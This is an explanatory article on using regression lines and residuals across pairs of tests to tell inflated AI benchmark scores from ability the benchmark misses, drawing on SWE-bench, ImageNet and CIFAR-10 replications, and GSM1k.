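# Using regression residuals to tell inflated benchmark scores from unmeasured ability

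## What does a model's distance from the fitted line tell us?

A benchmark is an established, usually public test for AI models, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, regulators and researchers use them to compare models. The scores matter as evidence of how a model will perform on work outside the test. If a model solves 85 percent of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, people expect it to solve a similar share of other problems of that kind and difficulty.

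A high benchmark score may come from ability, exposure to the questions, or narrow preparation. Exposure can happen because language models learn from internet text, which includes published benchmarks. In narrow preparation, the developer trains the model heavily on material like the benchmark's, and little of the gain carries over to other tasks. One way to tell these explanations apart is to give many models a second test of much the same ability and plot the two scores against each other. The points often fall near a straight line, and a model far from the line needs an explanation.

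A score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python programming tasks, reveals little by itself. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, and by February 2026 was advising developers to stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated". The top score had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI also reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6 percent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Exposure to the tasks was therefore raising scores while faulty tests lowered them, and nobody could determine the size of either effect from the 80.9 percent score.

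### Contamination and overfitting

Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers, either exact or reworded. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a web crawl may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, and a developer may also add the questions on purpose. A filter that removes only matching strings of words leaves the reworded versions in place.

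Benchmark overfitting means gains on a benchmark that do not carry over to other tests of the same ability, whatever the cause. One cause is contamination. Another is training on the test task, which means training on material that resembles a benchmark's task or format but does not contain its questions. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Bi and colleagues added multiple-choice questions to a model's training data. The model's scores rose by more than ten points on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but did not change on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union,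 covers both causes when it warns that systems trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may score higher than they would on unseen data.

Contamination can also occur without much overfitting. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) note in *Uncheatable Eval* that the same overlap between training data and test questions affects some models' scores more than others.

Not all authors use "contamination" this way. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define it by its effect, calling a model contaminated if, compared with other models, it does significantly better on the original benchmark than on a similar one. They argue that training sets are now so large that some overlap is almost certain, and that a developer who picks the version of a model with the best benchmark score inflates that score without any leak. Their "contamination" is therefore close to what others call overfitting. *Benchmark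 Contamination* (2026) splits the term into at least five failures, and a private test set addresses only one of them. When two outside coders applied its scheme to published documents, they agreed only weakly, with a median kappa of 0.21 (1 is perfect agreement). So a finding that a model "is contaminated" may be a claim about its training data or only about its scores, and the method described below measures only scores.

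### Five reference models and a line

The second score, called the comparison measure, can be a score on a newly written or private test, or a compression score, which measures how few bits a model needs to encode fresh text. The reference models are the models used to fit the line. Suppose there are five, with the invented scores in the first five rows of the table.

| Model | Benchmark | Comparison measure | Score the line predicts | Residual |
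|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 50 | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| Reference 2 | 60 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| Reference 3 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reference 4 | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| Reference 5 | 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| Model A | 75 | 67 | 55 | +12 |
| Model B | 85 | 50 | 65 | −15 |

Least squares is the usual way to choose the line. For any candidate line, take each reference model's vertical distance from it, square the distances and add them up; the fitted line is the one with the smallest total. The solution has a simple formula. The five benchmark scores average 70 and the five comparison scores average 50. For each model, multiply its distance from the first average by its distance from the second, and sum: 360 + 120 + 0 + 80 + 440 = 1,000. Then sum the squared distances from the benchmark average: 400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400 = 1,000. The slope is the first sum divided by the second, which is 1. The line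 has to pass through the two averages, so it is

comparison = benchmark − 20.

Its squared distances total 16. Sliding the line up by two points would raise the total to 36.

A residual is a model's observed comparison score minus the score the line predicts from its benchmark score. It is positive for models above the line and negative for models below it. The reference models all have residuals within two points of zero. Model A scores 75 on the benchmark, so the line predicts 55 on the comparison measure. It scores 67, which gives a residual of +12. The line predicts 65 for Model B, which scores 50, so its residual is −15.

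The fit excluded both A and B. Including B would lower the slope to about 0.84 and shrink B's residual from −15 to about −10.5, because an outlier pulls the line toward itself. Huang and colleagues similarly left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of their mathematics fit because a separate check had suggested that those models were trained on benchmark material.

The standard reading is that A has ability the benchmark misses and that B's benchmark score is inflated. A scores only 75 on the benchmark, but on the second test it beats the reference model with a benchmark score of 80. Only one reference model has a higher benchmark score than B, but on the second test B only ties with a model whose benchmark score is 70.

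### Swapping the axes

We can also estimate what a model should have scored on the benchmark, given its score on the comparison measure, by refitting the line to predict benchmark scores. B's comparison score of 50 gives an expected benchmark score of 70, but B scored 85. The inflation estimate, often written δ, is the observed score minus the expected score, so for B it is +15. A positive δ means that the benchmark score looks too high.

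So B's residual is −15 and its inflation estimate is +15. The two figures match in size because the slope is 1 and B's comparison score equals the reference average. They differ a little for A, whose residual is +12. The second fit gives A an expected benchmark score of about 86.7, and so a δ of −11.7. Least squares minimizes vertical distances in the first fit and horizontal distances in the second, so the two lines differ slightly. The difference hardly matters when the reference models are this close to the line, but it does matter when they are widely scattered, and separating signal from chance then depends partly on the choice of axis.

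Published work uses both directions, so "above the line" can be praise in one paper and an accusation in the next. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied image classifiers and predicted accuracy on a new or altered test from accuracy on the original one. They define the effective robustness of a model *f* as

ρ(*f*) = acc_out(*f*) − β(acc_in(*f*)),

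where acc_in and acc_out are the accuracies on the original and the new test and β is the fitted line. This is the residual of the example. (They fit the line on a rescaled version of accuracy, which changes the shape of β and leaves the logic alone.) A model above the line is the good case here, and they describe models more than one point above it as exceedingly rare.

Dekoninck and colleagues fit a curve instead of a straight line, and they predict the benchmark from the comparison measure, so the suspicious models are now those above the curve. Huang and colleagues also put the benchmark on the vertical axis, and the Qwen models they suspected of overfitting sit above their line. Their line slopes downward because the horizontal axis shows bits per character, and a better model needs fewer bits.

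The meaning of a residual's sign can flip again when lower scores are better. Tan and colleagues fit each model's compression rate on one type of text, such as computer code, against its overall compression rate. Because a lower rate is better, a negative residual marks a model that does better on that type of text than its overall rate predicts. To interpret a published residual, a reader needs to know which score the line predicts and whether a high value of that score is good.

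### Why the raw gap is not enough

A model's distance from the fitted line accounts for the comparison test being harder than the benchmark, which simply subtracting one score from the other does not. In the example, B scores 35 points lower on the comparison test than on the benchmark, but the reference models also drop by 18 to 22 points. The extra difficulty therefore explains about 20 points of B's drop, and only the remaining 15 need another explanation. Model A drops by 8 points, which could be mistaken for mild inflation if we looked only at raw gaps, even though A drops far less than the reference models.

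The same problem arises when comparing the two best-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI recommended Pro as Verified's successor in its February 2026 post. The first frontier pass rate it later cited for Pro's public tasks was 23.3 percent, more than 50 points below the scores on Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes Pro as more difficult by design, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The difference in scores alone therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from harder tasks and how much from inflated scores on Verified.

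Inflation can also be larger than the raw gap between two scores. Dekoninck and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 72 percent on the benchmark and 60 percent on the comparison test, a gap of 12 points. The comparison test is easier, and a typical model that scores 60 percent on it would score 37 percent on the benchmark. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, almost three times the raw gap.

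Nor is it generally possible to work out one allowance for difficulty and subtract it from everybody. That works in the five-model example only because the slope is 1. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line to 34 recent models, predicting scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from scores on SWE-bench Verified:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4.

By this line, a model that scores 60 on the coding benchmark should score about 77 on the science one, which is 17 points higher. A model that scores 80 should get about 87, which is only 7 points higher. The expected gap depends on the coding score, and the line accounts for this while a fixed allowance cannot. The slope also affects how easy inflation is to see. Because this line rises by about half a point for each point of coding score, ten points of inflation in the coding score would push a model only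 about five points below it.

Sometimes the two tests are equally hard, and then subtracting one score from the other is enough. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, divided its questions so that the published and held-out parts would be alike. Across 13 models, the two scores never differed by more than 0.16 points. A later model that scored several points higher on the published part would stand out without a regression. In *GIM* (2026), where 47 model configurations took a public and a private set of tasks, the points lie close to the diagonal, as expected from two equally hard tests.

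But we need to check that the public and held-out questions are equally difficult. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones, and 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public questions. Exposure to the public questions should have raised scores on them, if it had any effect. *AusClinBench* concludes only that the public questions are not easier for the models, and says that the comparison is not a test of contamination.

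### What both readings assume

The standard readings can be put as a small piece of algebra. Take an ordinary model whose ability earns it a score of *a* on the benchmark and *a* − 20 on the comparison measure. Add *i* points of inflation to its benchmark score, and add *e* points to its comparison score for ability that the benchmark misses. The residual is then

(*a* − 20 + *e*) − (*a* + *i* − 20) = *e* − *i*.

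The residual gives only the difference between missed ability and inflation, not the size of either. Model B's residual of −15 could come from 15 points of inflation and no missed ability, or from 25 points of inflation and 10 points of missed ability. People usually assume the first by setting *e* to zero. A model with 10 points of each would lie on the line, so neither would be noticed.

The algebra also accounts only for *e* and *i*, and some researchers interpret the same kind of distance differently. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* treats its residuals as profiles of skill. Google's models average 5.5 points above the line and count as "reasoning-rich", while Anthropic's average 6.9 points below and count as "coding-rich". The standard reading would make Anthropic's coding scores suspect, whereas this one takes its models to be better at programming than at science questions.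 Both averages are smaller than the line's typical error for a single model, 8.2 points. Huang and colleagues met the same ambiguity with the DeepSeek-Coder models, which score well above the line on two coding benchmarks. They suspected private training data that resembled the tests but had no reliable way to check. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) presents its own results as a difference associated with the benchmark, without naming training contamination as the cause.

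Treating B's residual of −15 as evidence of inflation, or A's +12 as evidence of unmeasured ability, requires assuming that only ability and inflation move a model off the line. It also requires assuming that uneven skills or bad luck on a short test would not put a model with an uninflated benchmark score below the line.

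## Why do models' scores on two tests fall near a line?

A residual is informative only if ordinary models stay close to the line, and fitting a line doesn't guarantee that they will. Two models with equal benchmark scores could score quite differently on a second test. The first good evidence that they usually score similarly came from image classification, where researchers had spent years choosing models by their accuracy on the same few test sets. The common view was that this must have inflated the scores.

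### Two rebuilt image tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* In CIFAR-10, a model sorts small photographs into ten classes, and in ImageNet, it sorts larger ones into a thousand. The new images had to come from the same sources and pass the same checks as the old ones, so that a model whose original score wasn't inflated should score about the same on the new test.

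For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and two graduate students on the team repeated the labeling process. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then picked the photographs that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team chose 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

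Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop. Yet the old scores predicted the new ones very well:

new = 1.69 × original − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new = 1.11 × original − 20.2 (ImageNet)

The models also kept almost the same order. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, but it stayed first. AlexNet, a well-known early network, ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet.

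A single model's scores aren't enough to tell whether such a drop comes from years of tuning on the old test or from harder images in the new one, but comparing many models helps. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning. If that tuning had inflated the scores, each extra point on the original test should have brought less than a point on the new one, and some of the highest scorers should have fallen in the ranking. Instead, both slopes were above 1 and the ranking held. Recht and colleagues concluded that benchmark overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drops and that the new images were slightly harder for the models. They admit that neither the slope nor the ranking would reveal tuning that had lifted every model's score by the same amount.

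To test how much the choice of images matters, they made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, using photographs that more workers had picked. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2 in one set and became a gain of 2.1 points in the other. The labels were correct in all three sets, so the selection rule alone moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

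Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found why the rebuilt ImageNet was harder even though its selection frequencies matched the original's. With only about ten workers per photograph, some poor photographs get a high selection frequency by luck. They compare these to fair coins that land heads ten times in a row and so look the same as coins rigged to always land heads. When 40 workers looked at each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original test and 80.7 percent for the new one. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy unexplained, and the slope of the line went from 1.13 to 1.01, give or take 0.09.

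The correction supports the view that harder images caused most of the ImageNet drop. It also weakens the argument from the slope, because a slope of 1.01 no longer shows that better models lose less. Still, growing inflation would have pushed the slope below 1, and there is no clear sign of that.

### Logit and probit scales

The slope also depends on the units. Accuracy cannot go above 100 percent, so a point means more near the top: going from 98 to 99 percent halves a model's errors, while going from 50 to 51 percent removes one error in fifty. The logit scale corrects for this by replacing an accuracy *p* with

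logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

On the logit scale, an accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes about 2.2, and 98 percent becomes about 3.9. Suppose a second test is harder than the benchmark, so that every model's score falls by exactly 1 on this scale.

| Benchmark | Benchmark logit | Comparison logit | Comparison measure | Gap in points | Residual from a line through the percentages |
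|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | −1.0 | 27% | 23 | +0.6 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 77% | 13 | −3.9 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 95% | 3 | +3.2 |

The three models in this example have no inflated scores or hidden ability, and their scores lie exactly on a line on the logit scale. But if we fit a least-squares line to the raw percentages, the middle model falls almost four points below the line and the top model about three points above it. We would normally interpret the middle model's residual as inflation. These residuals come entirely from fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve.

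The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test shows the same pattern in real data. The best model lost 2.9 percentage points, while a much weaker one, which started at 85.6 percent, lost 12.5. The best model's advantage disappears in logits, where it lost about 1.1 and the weaker one lost about 0.8. The slope of 1.69 is therefore due in large part to the percentage scale, and it is weaker evidence against benchmark overfitting than it first appears. The preserved ranking doesn't have this weakness, because changing the scale cannot change the order of the models.

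The probit scale has a similar effect. It replaces an accuracy with a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. Either scale usually works. Andreassen and colleagues use the logit scale, so their line appears as a curve on a plot of percentages.

### Why two tests should agree

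Recht and colleagues also gave a simple model of how a line can arise, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. In the model, each classifier has a single skill *s*, and each image has a difficulty τ. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent.

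Now suppose that the difficulties on a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Averaging over all the images gives

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

The probit is the inverse of Φ, so on the probit scale the accuracy is just (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is a straight line in *s*. The same holds for a second test with its own mean and variance. Since both scores depend on the same *s*, we can eliminate it:

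probit(new) = *u* × probit(original) + *v*,

with *u* = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and *v* = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1), where 1 marks the original test and 2 the new one.

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope *u* is 1 and every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale. If their difficulty varies more, *u* is below 1, so a slope below 1 is not by itself a sign of overfitting. The most important assumption is that each classifier has the same skill *s* on both tests. A classifier that has memorized part of the original test has, in effect, a higher *s* on that test than on the new one, so it falls below the line.

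*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the fact that classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Two classifiers that are each right on 80 percent of images would both be right on 64 percent if their errors were independent. Real classifiers agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mania and Sra prove that if classifiers agree enough in this way, their accuracies on two tests must fall roughly on a line, unless the difference between the tests is large.

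To see why agreement matters, suppose a weaker classifier never gets an image right that a stronger one gets wrong. All the images can then be put in a single order, with each classifier right up to some point and wrong after it. A classifier that gets further scores higher on both tests. If images from the old and new tests are mixed in a constant ratio throughout the order, the classifiers' scores on the two tests form a straight line. A big change in the kind of images breaks that ratio.

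Some direct evidence supports this account. Andreassen and colleagues found that some classifiers sit above the line partway through training, and that their predictions are unusually different from those of standard models. These classifiers were right on about 10 percent of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong, so they departed from the pattern of shared mistakes while they were above the line.

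### How widely the line holds

A rebuilt test is about as close to the original as a second test can be, so the line might have appeared only for such pairs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied a wider range of pairs in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods and random forests to modern neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. The second tests included rebuilt ones, other benchmarks with the same classes, artificially altered images, satellite photographs from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

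Their measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for. All these fits are on the probit scale:

| Original test | Second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
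| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, settings, training length or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. A residual is worth examining because these ordinary ways of making a model better or worse don't produce one. Using a different kind of training data sometimes did move models off the line. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife. A single line fitted to both groups would have given most models a residual that reflected only which group they belonged to.

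For some pairs of tests, the scores did not fall near a line. In Camelyon17, models trained to detect tumors in tissue images are tested on images from a hospital not in their training data. Models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also produced a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44.

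Miller and colleagues could partly explain the noise result. They analyzed a simplified problem in which each class is a cloud of points and the second test stretches and moves the clouds. A near-straight line follows if the clouds keep their shape and the direction of the move is unrelated to the models' training. Ordinary random noise changes the shape. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. The condition about training is relevant to contamination, although the theory doesn't cover contamination directly, because a model trained on the benchmark's own questions is far from independent of the difference between the two tests.

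### Weak, curved and downward lines

Later work found that models with better scores on the original test sometimes do worse on the second test. This happens when models can use a shortcut that works on only one of the tests. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) give the example of a background that appears with one kind of object in the original test's images and with another kind in the second test's images. A model that relies more on the background does better on the original test and worse on the second.

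They looked again at Camelyon17, using ten versions of one network. They retrained the last layer of each version many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every version, the retrained models that did better on familiar hospitals did slightly worse on the new one. The trade-off became obvious when they added models deliberately trained to rely on different features. But the downward pattern vanished when they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten versions together. They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because the models in those studies were too similar. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets.

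The relationship can also be curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, compared accuracy on the majority group in a dataset with accuracy on a minority group and found a crescent-shaped curve, which became more pronounced as the shortcut in the training data became stronger. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a nearly inverse relationship when models memorize wrongly labeled examples and the data also contains many irrelevant features. In that setting, more training data raised accuracy on the original test but lowered it on the shifted one.

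A strong positive correlation between scores on two tests can hide a negative one within part of the second test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. Across the whole second test, the correlation was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for the images that would make the correlation as low as possible, and checked the result on models not used in the search. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77 percent of the test, the correlation was −0.60. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so sampling chance doesn't explain the reversal. But the search was designed to find the worst case, and the size of such subsets varies a lot. In one dataset of objects in different artistic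 styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6 percent of the images.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the upward line appears because the second tests are poorly chosen and the shortcuts still work on them. This matters when looking for inflated scores, because memorized answers are also a shortcut, and they help on a second test that repeats the benchmark's questions or stays very close to them. A tight line between two such tests may mean only that the same shortcuts work on both.

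### Ceilings and floors

A line flattens when models approach the highest possible score on one of the tests. Alibaba's *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) has a clear case. It compares scores on several benchmarks with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test on which the models scored between 4.8 and 26.5 percent. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the line through eleven models is

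MATH-500 = 0.267 × Humanity's Last Exam + 90.8.

A model that got nothing right on the harder test would still have a predicted score of about 91 on the easier one. Raising the harder test's score from 10 to 20 percent adds only 2.7 points to the prediction, and the correlation is a modest 0.49.

When scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark, saturation can look like inflation. Kimi K2 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same MATH-500 scores, 97.1 and 96.7, but score 7.0 and 21.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. Any line that predicts Humanity's Last Exam scores from MATH-500 scores would predict nearly the same score for both models, so their residuals would differ by about 14 points. The scores on these two tests alone can't show whether Kimi's MATH-500 score is inflated or whether both models can solve nearly every problem in the set, leaving no room for Gemini's lead to show.

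A straight line can also predict scores above the maximum. For the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Alibaba's fitted line has a slope of 2.829 and an intercept of 34.09. GPT-5 scored 26.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the line predicts a score of 109 percent. GPT-5 actually scored 99.6 percent, which gives an inflation estimate of −9.5 and makes a nearly perfect score look too low.

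Fitting in logits prevents impossible predictions, but only if the true limits are 0 and 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100 percent, and that guessing gives 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options. The faulty tests OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would lower its ceiling this way. One remedy is to measure accuracy as a share of the usable range before taking logits. On a four-option test with no errors, 40 percent correct is 15 points above guessing out of a possible 75, or 20 percent of the range.

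### One ability behind many benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models test different things. One may have science questions and another programming tasks. Under the model of skill and difficulty, there is no reason to expect their scores to line up unless both depend on the same skill. The usual explanation is that both depend largely on general ability, so a language model with more of it does better on nearly everything.

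Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between each pair. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and so are unaffected by curvature in the relationship between scores. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The gap between the last two should be much wider if each subject called for a largely separate skill.

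Other studies use factor analysis or principal components to estimate how much of the variation in scores a single number per model can capture. These methods find the combinations of scores along which models differ most.

| Study | Data | Share of variance from one factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
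| *One Capability or Many?* (2026) | Frontier models | 79.4% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In *One Capability or Many?*, the first component's share of the variance rose further when the analysis used logits or ranks, as would be expected if ceilings and curvature had been hiding some of the agreement between tests. The remaining variance includes differences in specialization and chance as well as any inflation.

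Differences in model age also help explain these results. Newer models generally use more training compute and do better on almost any test, so a comparison that spans many years will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. In Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, this partly explains some of the high correlations for METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Current models do still differ on both. The Time Horizons data runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The high share that *One Capability or Many?* finds among frontier models suggests that age differences are only part of the explanation.

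A wide range of models can produce a high correlation even when the residuals are large. Suppose that models typically fall 5 points from the line. If their comparison scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might over several years of releases, the correlation is √(1 − 25/400), or about 0.97. If the models all come from one season and the standard deviation is 6 points, the same line and residual size give a correlation of √(1 − 25/36), or about 0.55. A residual of −5 is as ordinary in the first group as in the second, despite the higher correlation.

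Language-model benchmarks are also less alike than the rebuilt image tests and their originals. The tightest fit in Alibaba's comparison, between Humanity's Last Exam and the science questions of GPQA, has an R² of 0.80, compared with more than 0.99 for the rebuilt tests. With that much ordinary scatter, a model has to be far from the line before its distance needs a special explanation.

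## What can the benchmark be compared with?

The meaning of a residual depends on the second test. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of problems in the style of a mathematics benchmark, none of them copied from it. The model will do about as well on a second test in the same style as on the benchmark, so it will stay on the regression line. On a test in another style, it will lose part of the gain and fall below the line. A second test that closely resembles the benchmark therefore misses some kinds of inflation. However, a residual between similar tests has fewer explanations other than inflation, because the tests require nearly the same skills.

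Dekoninck and colleagues make use of this with three kinds of comparison test, ranging from reworded benchmark questions to a different benchmark for the same ability. Other researchers have used comparisons that are less similar to the benchmark, including some that don't involve questions at all.

### A rebuilt arithmetic test

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By June 2024 the top models scored above 95 percent on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) examined how far such scores reflected reasoning. Following the example of the rebuilt ImageNet test, they had people write GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems like those in GSM8K.

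Each GSM1k writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. To avoid contamination, nobody used a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 remained after this step and a final quality check. The team dropped another 170 to make the answers in GSM1k about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

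People could barely tell the two sets apart. Asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, also scored about the same on both tests. For one of them, GPT-2, the match is weak evidence because even its largest version solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems.

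Since the two tests are about equally hard, the residual is the GSM1k score minus the GSM8K score. People found GSM1k slightly easier, so if anything this understates inflation. Zhang and colleagues also ran the models with a second prompt that used different worked examples and a different answer format. The table gives some of their results, with residuals calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Residual | Residual, second prompt |
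|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | +3.1 | −6.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and the models of the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The developers of the strongest models may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data, but Zhang and colleagues lean toward the explanation that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. They point to Mistral Large, by their reading the only Mistral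 model without a drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model. If they are right, a residual of zero doesn't show that a model never saw the questions, because memorizing answers doesn't raise the score of a model that would have gotten them right anyway.

A negative residual doesn't mean the model lacks the ability, either. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, not far behind Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

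The last column of the table shows that changing the prompt could move a single model's residual by several points, although the broad pattern across model families was similar with both prompts. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7 percent on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0 percent with the second, and its residual went from +3.1 to −6.4. The scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer, so it marked some correct answers wrong when the model did not follow the expected format. This probably caused most of the low first score.

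To see whether memorization explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the exact text of GSM8K's test questions. A model usually finds text more probable if it has trained on it. Models with larger drops did tend to find the questions more probable, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.03), and some models broke the pattern completely:

- Mixtral-8x22B found the questions less probable than any other model did, and its instruction-tuned version found them more probable than any other. Their drops were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
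- The Llemma models found the questions highly probable but showed almost no drop. Their training data is public, and their developers found a few GSM8K problems in it.
- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not find the questions especially probable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on information about the correct solution steps without including the questions.

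Scores can therefore drop when there is no sign of memorized text, and exposure doesn't always cause a drop. Zhang and colleagues mention that developers may also cause one by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on it. GSM1k should only partly reveal the effect of similar training data. Its problems are so like GSM8K's that training on similar problems should improve scores on both, and a gain that carries over to GSM1k leaves no residual.

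A rebuilt test is also useful for only a limited time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. Once the questions are public, they can enter training data just as GSM8K's did.

### Fresh questions

Another way to test models on questions that weren't in their training data is to keep adding new ones. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this for programming, and covers other coding work besides writing new code. The paper compares models' LiveCodeBench results with their scores on HumanEval, an older benchmark of short Python tasks, and reports "potential overfitting" on HumanEval.

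"Potential" is the right word because the new problems differ from the old ones in more than age. A model trained mainly on short Python functions may do well on HumanEval and badly on a wider range of problems, even if it has never seen a HumanEval question. A rebuilt HumanEval would probably not detect this kind of training on the test task. But a model that is simply weaker at the new kind of problem could have the same residual.

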